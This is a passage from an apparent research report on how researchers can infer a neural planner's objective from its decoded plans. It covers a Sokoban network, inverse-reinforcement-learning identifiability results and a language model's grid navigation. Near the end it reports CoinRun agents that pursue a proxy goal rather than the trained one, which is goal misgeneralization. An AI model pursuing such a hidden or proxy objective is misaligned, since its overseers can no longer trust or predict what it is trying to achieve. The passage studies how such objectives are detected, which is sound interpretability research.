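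A single plan leaves most of the objective undetermined. If a level has 40 squares without walls, a player and four boxes can occupy them in about 3.3 million arrangements, and the three-push plan passes through only four of these. The rewards in the other arrangements hardly affect the plan unless one is large enough to justify a detour. Suppose the network's objective included a reward of 15 for pushing the last box into a particular corner, where the level is lost. If the corner were twenty steps away, the reward's discounted value would be about 8.2, and the network would still push the box to its target for 10.06. The decoded plan would not reveal that the objective contained a larger reward than the one for solving the level. If the corner were only ten steps away, the discounted value would be about 11.1 and the plan would change.

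Other levels have different walls, so their positions are different states. Strictly speaking, a plan in one level does not constrain the reward in any other. Researchers who generalize from one level assume that the network applies the same simple criterion everywhere, such as "boxes on targets". That may well be true of a small network trained on hundreds of thousands of similar levels, but the researchers base this assumption on their knowledge of the training, not on the plan.

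A researcher who has the network can recover much of what one plan leaves out by running the network on other positions and reading the policy head each time. With enough positions, the data moves from the last row of the table towards the second, but it cannot reach the first. Only the first row removes the ambiguity from potential shaping, and it requires the planner's own Q-values, which would have to come from the network's value estimates rather than its plans.

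### Plans the network considers and drops

Activations can reveal earlier versions of a network's plan, which an observer of behaviour never sees. Besides the blocked corridor route that the Sokoban network gave up, Bush and colleagues show it changing which target it plans to push a box to. They interpret such changes as the network realizing that a plan is infeasible or could be improved.

If a network drafts plan A and then replaces it with plan B, this may be evidence that it prefers B to A. Comparisons like this are a standard source of data about rewards. To train AI systems on human judgement, developers often ask people which of two pieces of behaviour is better and fit a reward function to their answers. A network's drafts might provide the same kind of data without anyone asking it.

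Skalse and colleagues also show that even perfect comparisons would have limits. Suppose a researcher could learn, without error, how a planner ranks every pair of complete plans. Multiplying the reward by a positive number would not change these rankings, and neither would shaping, as long as the potential is the same in every starting state. In the chain, for example, "go, go" from s0 is worth 0.9 and staying for ever is worth 0 under both the original reward and the twin, so no comparison between complete plans from s0 can tell the two rewards apart.

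Comparisons between *pieces* of plans can reveal more about the reward. For example, the last move, from s1 to the goal, is worth 1 under the original reward and −4 under the twin, so a planner that compared that move with doing nothing would choose differently under the two rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of all possible fragments, with more mistakes when fragments are closer in value, completely determine the reward, except for transitions that cannot happen.

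This could work for Sokoban, where the drafts are often fragments (a few arrows leading away from a box or back from a target), but only if the planner compares the fragments' immediate rewards alone. Nobody has shown that the Sokoban network does this. A sensible planner would add an estimate of what could follow each fragment, and then the potentials cancel again. In the original chain, the fragment "go from s0" earns 0 and leads to a state worth 1, for a discounted total of 0.9. In the twin, it earns 4.5 and leads to a state worth −4, which again gives 0.9.

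A more basic problem is that a dropped draft may not reflect a preference at all. The abandoned corridor route would not have got the box to its target. A planner would drop that route whether its objective was to put boxes on targets, to put boxes against the right-hand wall (if it was aiming for the same square), or to end the episode. Dropping the route is therefore not evidence for any one of these objectives over the others.

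The appearance of a draft plan does not show that the network ever treated it as possible. Bush and colleagues found that the network forms plans even in altered levels that contain no player, where nobody could carry them out. Early arrows may be closer to guesses about where boxes tend to go than to options the network has evaluated.

The order of the search can also decide which draft the network keeps. The network may sometimes have kept its longer route after the researchers removed a wall because it had already stopped searching. If so, that choice is not evidence of its preferences, even though the first five of the six objectives all favour the shorter route. The same could be true when the network drops a draft because it completed another route first.

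A route that the network drafted and then dropped can still be useful if a researcher checks it. Sokoban's rules are exact, so the researcher can replay the route in the game to see whether it works. If it does, the next step is to work out its value under each candidate objective, since an unworkable route provides no comparison. A shorter and a longer workable route to the same target would rank the same way under nearly all of the objectives. A better test would compare a route to a target in the middle of the board with a route to an empty square by the right-hand wall. If the network drafted both in full and then dropped the one to the wall, that would count against the right-wall objective. The researcher would also have to show that the network represented both routes as possible and that the choice did not simply depend on which one it finished first.

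## Telling the objective apart from the planner's habits and beliefs

A real network may not pick the plan it ranks highest, and it may represent the game incorrectly. Suppose it pushes a box to its target by a longer route than necessary. Its objective may favour something about the longer route, its search may have missed the shorter one, or it may represent an open square as a wall. Often, neither behaviour alone nor a decoded plan is enough to tell which explanation is right.

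### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) asked in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* whether an observer can work out both what an agent wants and how well it plans. They had people in mind, but their mathematics covers any agent. They describe an agent as a pair consisting of a reward function R and a planner p. The planner maps a reward function to a policy, so it contains all of the agent's skill and biases. A pair is *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π.

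The observer in this setting knows what the policy does in every state. Even so, for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always returns that policy. A researcher who allows every possible planner therefore cannot exclude any reward for the Sokoban network. Even a reward for trapping boxes in corners is possible, if the planner is very bad at pursuing it.

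This ambiguity is a worse problem than the ambiguity from shaping or scaling, which change the reward but not which policies are best. Watching the agent in more environments may not resolve it, because a planner can plan oddly in all of them. Mistaking the reward could also lead to large losses. Whatever a second agent does to serve the first agent's reward, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward that fits the evidence.

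### Why preferring the simplest split does not help

Preferring simple explanations does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest program that generates it, and they give three absurd pairs that have short programs.

| Planner | Reward | Where the policy comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns one fixed policy, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | The planner contains all of it |
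| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action the policy takes, 0 for any other | The reward contains all of it |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action the policy takes, 0 for any other | The reward contains all of it, and the two reversals cancel |

Applied to the Sokoban network, the greedy pair amounts to the claim that the network pushes right because it likes doing whatever it does.

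Each of the three pairs in the table is at most slightly longer than the simplest compatible pair. Running the simplest pair's planner on its reward produces the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three. A sensible pair can also be reversed by adding only two minus signs. If a competent planner with a reward for boxes on targets produces the policy, so does a planner that minimizes reward, given a penalty for boxes on targets. Favoring simpler pairs therefore cannot distinguish a reward from its exact opposite. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, since the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy itself.

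Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the sensible pair of planner and objective can be at most slightly simpler than the absurd pairs. They also conjecture that it is usually more complex, but their arguments for this are about people. Human biases are intricate. For example, irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Cultures also disagree about what counts as rational, and nobody has found a formula that separates human preferences from human errors.

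These arguments are weaker for a small network trained on one game. "Search for routes that take boxes to targets" may well be the shortest description of most of what the network does. But a compatible pair of planner and objective has to reproduce the policy exactly, including its odd choices, and each odd choice makes the sensible description longer. In any case, the description of the reversed pair is still nearly the same length as that of the sensible one.

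Choosing among the planner and reward pairs that fit the same behavior requires an assumption about which rewards are plausible, or about what counts as roughly rational planning. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and argue that observation alone cannot supply them. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning usually make one by choosing a standard planner in advance, such as one that discounts the future exponentially and is indifferent to risk. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* states that such planners are wrong in most applications. It cites experiments in which assuming the wrong planner sometimes led to large errors in the inferred reward, and the errors shrank as the model of the planner improved. A researcher who can read even part of the planner from a network's weights therefore has an advantage over someone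 who only watches the network play.

### What a located search rules out

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only with four tens, but he is betting as if he has them. Alice calls. She may want the money and think she will probably win. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him by flattering his ego, and take his confident betting as a sign that he will win. In this hand the two rewards are exact opposites, but both explain her call.

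Alice's algorithm could reveal her objective. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* half. Armstrong and Mindermann add that the variables must mean what their names suggest. A neural network's channels have no names. Researchers called some of the Sokoban network's channels "path channels" because their activity matched later movements, and any conclusion about the network's objective relies on labels like these.

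If we accept the labels, the search inside the Sokoban network is strong evidence against pairing a greedy planner with a reward for "whatever the policy does". A greedy planner considers only the immediate reward, but the network stores moves up to about 50 steps ahead, and a wall at the far end of a route can make it drop the beginning. The network would also have to determine its move before it could score that move under such a reward, but its next move comes from the route planned for the player, which is shaped by the routes planned for the boxes.

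The indifferent pair is harder to dismiss. Finding a search rules out the version in which the network has memorized a response to each position. But the search doesn't take a reward as input. Targets start new routes because fixed weights make them do so, and one could fairly describe the whole network as a fixed routine for joining boxes to targets, with no separate objective. To justify separating the objective from the planner, researchers would have to find a part they could change so that the same search served a different objective, such as routing boxes to another kind of square.

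No evidence from inside the network rules out the reversed pair, in which the reward is negated and the planner minimizes it. When two routes compete, the one with the stronger activation wins. We can treat activation as a measure of how good a route is, which seems natural, or as a measure of how bad it is and say that the network picks the worst route. Both readings make the same predictions, even about what happens when researchers edit the activations. The sign of an activation doesn't settle the matter, because Taufeeque and colleagues found that some channels represent a planned move with a *negative* activation. The practical solution is to adopt the convention that whatever the search steers towards is good, and to always report the reward together with the planner, because an ordinary agent given the reversed reward would keep boxes off the targets.

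### How the Sokoban network chooses a route

After ruling out absurd pairs, we still have to decide how much of the network's behaviour to attribute to its objective and how much to the way it searches. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the search in enough detail to make this question concrete.

1. The network's input weights raise the activation of path channels on squares next to boxes, targets and the player. These are the first pieces of each route.
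2. *Plan extension kernels*, small grids of weights that link a channel's activity on one square to later activity on its neighbours, lengthen the pieces. Some extend a route forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. Each application moves the route one square.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activation. The same kernels carry it back along a route that has run into an obstacle, which erases the route's last few squares and lets another route emerge.
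4. A *winner-takes-all* mechanism settles conflicts. On each square, the channels for imminent moves in different directions suppress one another, so the strongest soon silences the rest.

The researchers tested the last step on a level with two equally good routes, one down and then right, the other right and then down. Both routes appeared at first with similar strength, but one disappeared within about two moves. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes remained.

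When the "down" and "right" channels compete, "down" wins ties because it reinforces itself more strongly. This difference in the weights can explain the network's choices, and it need not reflect anything the network is trying to achieve. An observer who assumed a perfect planner might instead attribute these choices to a slight preference for downward pushes.

The same mechanism makes the network favour short routes. Routes grow one square at a time, so a short one usually connects the box and target before a long one does, and it then suppresses the other routes. The path activations carry no discount or penalty for length.

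Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this mechanism to make the network take the longer of two routes. In one level, a box could reach its target by a path of 7 squares or a path of 13. Before the first move, the researchers wrote both paths into the network's memory, leaving out two squares of each. The network completed both, but the longer path had higher activation because its missing squares suited the kernels that extend a route in a straight line, which are stronger than those that turn corners. The network then kept the longer path and erased the shorter one. When the researchers left out three squares of the longer path and two of the shorter, the network kept the shorter path.

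The network's choice of the long route was a poor one under the training reward. If the box were the last one and each square took one push, the short route would be worth about 8.5 and the long one about 6.5. Without the step cost, the values would be about 9.2 and 7.6, so discounting alone should have favoured the short route. An observer who assumed perfect planning would have to suppose that something about the long route was worth two extra points. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude instead that the network favours whichever route is closer to completion, and that in ordinary play this is nearly always the shorter one.

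The experiment used one level and a memory state that the network would be unlikely to reach on its own. It shows that the winner-takes-all step can ignore length, but not how often this happens in normal play.

### A step cost or a habit of the search?

Two accounts fit these results. In the first, the network's objective is to get boxes onto targets by any route, with no step penalty or discounting, and it takes short routes only because its search finds them first. In the second, training built the step penalty into the planner. Networks that wasted steps received less reward, so training favoured weights that lead the planner to choose short routes, and choosing the route found first is how this network represents the penalty.

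Both accounts make the same predictions for most levels. To choose between them, researchers could look for the following evidence:

| Evidence | If so, it favours |
|---|---|
| A network trained with no step cost and almost no discounting still takes short routes just as reliably | A habit of the search |
| Networks trained with larger step costs take short routes more reliably | A built-in step cost |
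| The network keeps a complete long route when a complete short one is also available and it has time to compare them | A habit of the search |
| The network saves steps in ways that the race between routes cannot explain | A built-in step cost |

Nobody appears to have run the two training comparisons. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kernels and the same competition between channels in four other networks, but they trained all four the same way, so the results cannot distinguish between the accounts. For the third kind of evidence, Bush and colleagues' wall-removal examples, described earlier, offer some support for both accounts.

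There is a hint of the fourth kind. Taufeeque and colleagues report that the network sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves a second box, and then returns to the first, which reduces the distance the player walks. The search they describe is a race between routes for a single box, which wouldn't produce this behavior, so some other part of the network may be sensitive to the number of steps. They also report that moving the player by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, can change the chosen plan in ways that don't match the best solution, which looks more like habit.

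Even the preference for straight lines is ambiguous. Each time a box changes direction, the player must make at least two extra moves to walk round it. Stronger kernels for straight routes might therefore be an accident of training or a crude way of saving steps.

If the race is the only reason short routes win, no further measurement will show whether it belongs to the planner or to the objective. Assigning it to one or the other would be a normative choice in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. A researcher can avoid that choice by reporting that the network favours routes that connect early, and that these are usually the short ones on levels like those in training.

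The distinction matters more when conditions change. On boards much larger than those in training, the network leaves some levels unsolved. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activations representing long routes fade before the two ends meet. On a zigzag level that can be made any size, the original network failed on boards larger than 15 by 15, but it solved them up to 25 by 25 when the researchers multiplied the weights that update and maintain its memory by 1.2. The failure came from the planner, not from an objective that ignores distant targets, and the researchers corrected it without giving the network a new objective.

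### Beliefs as a third unknown

Even a perfect planner that wants boxes on targets will make a bad push if it is wrong about where the walls are. An agent's beliefs about the present state and the rules are therefore a third unknown. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) treats the agent's reward function, its belief about how actions change the world, and how they actually change it as three separate things to estimate. The economists Rawat and Rust similarly describe their field's aim as inferring a person's discount factor, reward and beliefs from their decision rule.

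In one large level, the Sokoban network planned a route that ran into a wall. The wall produced negative activation, and the network backed up and found another route. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the activation at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall, as if it were not there. This new plan did not require any change in the network's objective.

Knowing an agent's objective still wouldn't reveal its beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to get the best average outcome. It has learned exactly how patients respond to each, including what happens to their blood pressure. Some patients then start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a healthy level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the disease that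 both fit everything the AI has seen. If the AI believes the first model, it expects treatment B to succeed in 80% of these patients and treatment A in 20%. If it believes the second, it expects A to succeed in 80% and B in 40%. An observer who knows the AI's objective and has watched it treat any number of ordinary patients still cannot tell which treatment it will choose for patients on the second drug.

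Conversely, two such systems could have the same objective but make different choices for the new patients because they had different beliefs about blood pressure. An observer might then wrongly infer that their objectives differed.

Knowing either a planner's goals or its beliefs makes the other easier to infer. We can guess what a dog believes about an unattended sandwich because we are fairly sure that it wants the sandwich. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that with language models we are often unsure of both, which leaves any explanation of their behaviour "very underdetermined". One approach is to read the beliefs from the model's activations and check whether its actions make sense given those beliefs.

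### Reading a language model's map of a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues tried this with GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI language model, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). They gave it text grids of open squares and walls and told it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. The model saw the whole grid, reasoned briefly, and chose one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 and from completely open to maze-like. Since the researchers could compute the shortest routes, they knew which moves were mistakes.

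The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so there was no sign of a simple habit such as favouring one direction.

The researchers then trained a probe to predict what occupied each square (the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing) from the model's activations just before it began to reason, and combined the predictions into a map of the grid. The probe classified roughly 70% of squares correctly, and 75.7% on 11 by 11 grids, where a linear probe classified only 39.1% correctly. The more accurate probe had a hidden layer of 1,024 units, so it could do more computation of its own than the simple probes used for Sokoban.

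The decoded maps usually placed the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions, but they often marked several neighbouring squares as well and were poor at locating walls. Their accuracy fell from 75% before the model reasoned to 60% afterwards. Arghal and colleagues suggest that by then the model's activations had shifted from describing the grid to choosing the next move.

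Arghal and colleagues next compared the model's moves with the best moves on the map decoded from it. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. They infer that many of the model's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This is the right kind of test for separating beliefs from objectives, but the figure is weaker evidence than it looks. On an open grid, a randomly placed goal would make any given move a good one almost half the time, so even a meaningless map would make many mistakes look like good moves. In the densest mazes, where such chance matches should be less common, the figure was 37.4%. The reverse comparison also raises doubts, because 61% to 87% of the moves that were suboptimal on the decoded map, depending on grid size, were optimal on the real grid. In those cases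 the model probably had better information than the probe recovered.

Overall, the real grid predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded maps did. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to reducing a blurry map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did. But allowing more candidates would raise almost any map's score, because more moves then count as optimal.

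Their attempt to decode plans had limited success. A probe that tried to predict the model's next ten moves all at once got the first move right 66.5% of the time after reasoning and 41.5% before. At best, it got the first five moves all correct 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. The activations therefore contain some information about later moves, but far less than researchers have recovered from the Sokoban network. Random guessing is also an easy baseline to beat, since routes through a grid often continue in the same direction.

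Finally, the researchers tested whether the model uses the decoded information. They made pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that the correct move also differed, and replaced the model's activations for one grid with those for the other. Replacing them at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Replacing them at every layer did change it, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer. But replacing everything the model has computed about a grid is close to showing it a different grid, so this result is little evidence that the model uses the decoded map. The map may reflect beliefs that the model acts on, or it may be information that can be decoded at a point where the model does not use it.

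### The useless key

One of Arghal and colleagues' experiments involves objectives, habits and beliefs at once. In some grids, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model had to collect a key first. It did so in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which now served no purpose. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Only about 3% of its moves were non-optimal, but 75% of those went towards the key.

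In another set of grids, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs. If it had no preference between the routes, we would expect it to do so in about half.

The model might value keys for their own sake, at least a little, which would explain why it usually takes one when doing so has no downside. Or it might have a habit of moving towards keys, whatever its objective. Arghal and colleagues favour an explanation like the second. They conjecture that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes interferes with the task in the prompt.

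A mistaken belief is just as plausible. The prompt for these grids explained how doors work, included a door in its example, and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before opening one. After reading this, a model might lose track of whether its own grid contained a door. It would then be pursuing the objective it was given, but acting on a false belief.

The published results fit all three explanations, but further experiments could separate them. If the model stopped collecting keys once the prompt stated that there was no door, this would suggest a mistaken belief. If it kept collecting them, the researchers could place the key at different distances from the shortest route. An agent that valued the key should accept detours up to a roughly constant length and refuse longer ones, while a habit would more likely depend on incidental features, such as whether the key was nearby or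 in the direction the agent was already moving.

The model's written reasoning might also mention a door that isn't there. The decoded maps cannot yet reveal a false belief about a key or a door, because the researchers trained their probe to recognize only the agent, the goal, walls and open squares.

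## Varying the environment to rule objectives out

Two objectives that lead to the same plan in one level may lead to different plans in another. If a researcher decodes the network's plan in a level where the two differ, it can match at most one of them. Removing the locked door but leaving the key in the grid experiment above was a test of this kind.

The procedure is:

1. List the objectives that fit the plans decoded so far.
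2. Find or build a level in which two of them recommend different plans.
3. Decode the network's plan in that level.
4. Strike out any objective that recommended something else.
5. Repeat until no available level separates the objectives that remain.

### Testing the six Sokoban objectives

Sokoban's rules are exact, so a researcher can compute the best plan under each objective before looking at the network. The table shows the results for the six objectives that fitted the three-push plan. "All three versions" means the training reward, the same reward without its step cost, and the training reward doubled.

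| New level | What the objectives recommend | What the decoded plan can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The target moves off the wall, to a square two above the box | Right wall: push right three times. Training reward (all three versions) and end the episode: push up twice | The right-wall objective, or the other four |
| The box can reach its target by a short route or a long one | All five take the short route | Nothing, unless it rules out all five |
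| One box is stuck in a corner, but another can still reach a target in the middle of the board | Training reward (all three versions): push the free box onto the target. Right wall: push it to the wall. End the episode: no preference | The right-wall objective, and "end the episode" unless its ties happen to break towards the target |
| One plan places a box at once and finishes in 23 steps. Another places its first box at step 17 and finishes in 21 | Without the step cost: the 23-step plan. Training reward, its double and end the episode: the 21-step plan | The training reward with its step cost, or without it |
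| Any level | The training reward and its double always agree | No level separates this pair |
| Any level | Nothing: no preference | No level strictly rules out the zero reward |

The fourth level separates the two rewards only weakly. Such a level could arise if the first box, once on its target, blocked the player's shortest way to the other box. Without the step cost, the 23-step plan is worth 6.63 and the 21-step plan 6.60. With it, they are worth 4.95 and 5.02. A perfect planner would choose the longer plan without the step cost and the shorter plan with it, but the differences are about 1% of the total, and biases in a real network's search could easily outweigh them.

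The right-wall objective, by contrast, was never a serious candidate, because an agent that pursued it would fail most levels. Researchers need to test the rival objectives that ordinary levels can't distinguish from getting boxes onto targets. One of these, mentioned at the start of this report, is to leave no target uncovered, whatever covers it. A researcher could test for it with a board on which one box is permanently stuck, so one target stays uncovered after the player has placed the other three boxes. If the network then planned to leave the player standing on that target, that would favour this objective over getting boxes onto targets.

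### An experimenter who can change anything

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much an experimenter could learn by choosing the environments. They divide the ambiguity into two kinds. *Representational* ambiguity remains in every environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states create the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and a constant reward fits any behaviour. *Experimental* ambiguity remains only because two rewards lead to the same behaviour in the environments observed so far, though they would lead to different behaviour in others. The ambiguity between the original training reward and the doubled one is representational, while the ambiguity between the original and the right-wall objective is experimental.

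They prove that an experimenter who can set the transition dynamics at will can remove all the experimental ambiguity, and can do so quickly. Their method has two stages:

1. Pair up the states, and let the agent either stay in its present state or switch to the other one in the pair. Its choice shows which of the two it prefers. One experiment can test every pair at once and so halve the number of candidates for the best state. The same method finds the worst state.
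2. In each remaining state, let the agent choose between staying there for ever and taking a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. Adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent shows where that state's reward lies between the two extremes.

With d states and a permitted error of ε, the number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε). In the earlier example, which had 3.3 million arrangements of a player and four boxes, it would take about 22 experiments to find the best arrangement, another 22 to find the worst, and seven more to place all the others to within 1%.

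No one could run those 51 experiments in Sokoban. They would require moves that carry the player and all four boxes from one arrangement to an unrelated one, and for each experiment, the experimenter would have to know what the agent does in all 3.3 million arrangements. The proof also assumes that the agent acts optimally in every environment and that its reward depends only on the state. The second assumption excludes most shaped twins from the start, because the shaping term depends on both the state where a move begins and the state where it ends.

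Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only move the walls of a maze. In their example, an agent always takes the shortest route to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, though less, and pass through y whenever a shortest route goes through it. The agent's behavior in a second maze shows that y has some value to it. A third maze shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, which begins to show how much it values each square.

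They propose choosing the next maze greedily, by picking the one guaranteed to rule out the largest share of the remaining reward functions, whatever the agent does in it. This takes only a logarithmic factor more mazes than the best possible strategy. They tested the approach on simulated agents in 10 by 10 grids, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best of more than a thousand variants of the standard method misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5.

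### Changing the rules of the three-state chain

The three-state chain shows how changing the rules can distinguish a reward from its shaped twin. In the original game, "go" at s1 takes the agent to the goal. Suppose "go" now leaves the agent at s1, while every action earns the same reward as before. Under the original reward, repeating "go" earns 1 each time, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while "stay" earns nothing. Under the twin, repeating "go" earns −4 each time, for a total of −40, while repeating "stay" earns −0.5 each time, for a total of −5. An agent maximizing the original reward would therefore choose "go", while one maximizing the twin would choose "stay".

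But this change does not expose every twin. The twin above came from a potential of 5 at s1. Putting that potential at s0 instead gives rewards of −5 for "go" and −0.5 for "stay" at s0, and leaves the rewards at s1 unchanged. The table shows the best moves at s0 and s1, in that order.

| What "go" does at s1 | Original | Twin with Φ(s1) = 5 | Twin with Φ(s0) = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the agent to the goal | go, go | go, go | go, go |
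| Leaves the agent at s1 | go, go | either, stay | go, go |
| Returns the agent to s0 | go, go | go, go | either, stay |

Each new rule exposes one twin and misses the other, so the experimenter needs both.

Cao and colleagues study the noisy agents described earlier, which maximize reward plus a bonus for varied choices. They prove that if a researcher knows such an agent's policies in two environments that differ enough, only one reward function fits both, up to an added constant. In each environment, the rewards that fit the policy are shaped versions of one another, and the shaping depends on that environment's transitions. A rival to the true reward would therefore have to be a shaped version of it in both environments. Cao and colleagues call two environments *value-distinguishing* if the only rewards that meet this requirement differ from the true one by a constant. With n states and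 k actions, a rival has to satisfy n × k equations with only 2n unknowns, so two environments are often enough when the agent has several actions with varied effects. If the environments are barely value-distinguishing, small errors in the measured policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

That condition is awkward to check directly, but *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an equivalent test that a computer can run. The researcher combines the transition probabilities and discount factors of the two environments into one stacked matrix. For n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2n − 1. In 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35. The test extends to three or more environments.

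These results require the reward to be a fixed function of state and action. In the altered chain, the twin still gave −4 for "go" at s1, although "go" no longer led to the goal. If the shaping also depends on the next state, it changes with the dynamics. "Go" at s1 now leads back to s1, so it earns 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = 0.5 per step, for a total of 5 over time, against −5 for "stay". This difference of 10 is the same as under the original reward. As noted earlier, no change in the dynamics can rule out a reward shaped this way.

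Sokoban's training reward depends on what happens, such as a box landing on a target, and not on which key is pressed in a given position. If the network's objective works the same way, changing the rules will never separate it from its shaped twins, but changing the discount factor could. With a discount factor of 0.5 and the same rewards, a planner pursuing the twin with Φ(s1) = 5 would stay at s1 forever, for a total reward of −1, rather than reach the goal for a total of −4. But a researcher cannot adjust a trained network's discounting, and training a second network with a different discount factor would produce another planner, possibly with another objective.

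### Predicting behaviour without identifying the reward

Some ambiguity remains however many environments the researcher tries. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any game with an *exogenous* variable, one whose changes depend only on its own previous value. Wind is an example. An agent may prefer a north wind, but it cannot cause one, so the preference never affects its choices.

This kind of ambiguity does not always prevent researchers from predicting an agent's behaviour. Rolland and colleagues simulated agents on a 100-square grid where wind blew them off course. After they had observed four agents, each in a different pattern of wind, observing more agents gave them no new information about the reward. They still had not identified it, but the reward they had recovered produced the right policy for wind patterns they had not observed. They prove that observations in some environments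 are enough to predict an agent's behaviour in another if and only if observing the agent there would not narrow the set of possible rewards further.

Someone studying a planner may therefore not need to know its full reward function. A researcher who wants to predict what the network will do on a certain class of boards can stop testing once all the remaining objectives lead to the same behavior on those boards.

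### One formula for many levels

These theorems do not fully cover the Sokoban table. They hold the states and the reward fixed and change only what the actions do. Adding a wall fits this setup because we can treat the positions of the player and boxes as the state and the walls as part of the rules. But a new target changes the reward for the same arrangement of boxes, so that test relies on the earlier assumption that the network applies one formula to every board.

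Researchers often make this assumption explicit by treating the reward as a weighted sum of features that all the environments share. In an economic model of a firm's investment, for example, Rolland and colleagues could not identify an unrestricted reward, but they identified the reward exactly by assuming it was a weighted sum of three known quantities.

The environments still have to let the agent trade the features off against one another. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that unlimited data from one environment cannot distinguish some rewards if a second environment offers trade-offs that the first does not. In their example, the agent has the same reward in two small grids of white and grey squares, but the layouts differ, and optimal behaviour in one grid leaves a strictly larger set of possible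 rewards than in the other. In Sokoban, if all the routes to a target had the same number of turns, no plan could show whether the network's objective penalised turns.

Larian and colleagues then tested how much the choice of environment matters. They generated 50 grids, set ten aside, and used the rest to teach a simulated learner a reward. One method selected the grids that exposed the most new constraints on the reward, then selected examples within them. The learner's policies were perfect on the ten unseen grids. Its policies were worse when the same number of examples was spread at random over the grids. When the examples were demonstrations of good behaviour, the selective method needed only about four grids on average.

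These figures overstate how well the method would work for interpretability, because the teacher knew the true reward and could work out which grids would reveal it. A researcher testing a network does not know its objective, and has to choose boards that would be informative whichever candidate is right, as Amin and Singh's greedy rule does.

### Reading plans on altered boards

Decoding makes this kind of testing faster, because a researcher can show the network a board, read the plan after a few ticks and move on to the next board without playing the level. But if the network would carry out the plan, the researcher learns nothing more from reading it than from watching the network play.

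The decoded plan adds more to what behaviour shows when the network does not carry it out. If a box gets stuck halfway, behaviour alone may not show where the planned route ended. The decoded plan may show that the route led to a target, and that the network failed through poor planning rather than because its objective was to put the box somewhere else.

Bush and colleagues decoded their network's plans on several kinds of board that were not in its training data. On boards with five or six boxes and as many targets, the network still formed routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers added a wall after the first step to block an obvious route, the network planned another route in all five published examples. Its planning therefore does not require exactly four boxes or fixed walls. But these boards do not distinguish the objective "boxes on targets" from "finish the level", because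 the same routes achieve both.

The boards with no player are harder to interpret. Bush and colleagues take the network's routes there as evidence that it searches for ways to connect boxes and targets, which is a reasonable description of the search. But nothing on these boards can move without a player, so all plans are worth the same under each of the six objectives, and the arrows provide little evidence of what the search is for. On some of these boards, the network formed a plan and then lost it many steps later, which the researchers could not explain.

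On a board without a player, the arrows also can't be checked against the agent's later behaviour, because the agent does nothing.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiments of this kind used behaviour rather than decoded plans. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so getting the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same reward.

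The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for something other than the training reward. They compare it to Amin and Singh's experimental ambiguity, since the training levels never separated reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level.

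Moving the coin ruled out "get the coin" but left at least two candidates, "move right" and "go to the wall". Langosco and colleagues tested between these by making the end wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. This ruled out "go to the wall" but left other candidates, such as "get as far as possible from the start", and researchers can only eliminate candidates that someone has thought of.

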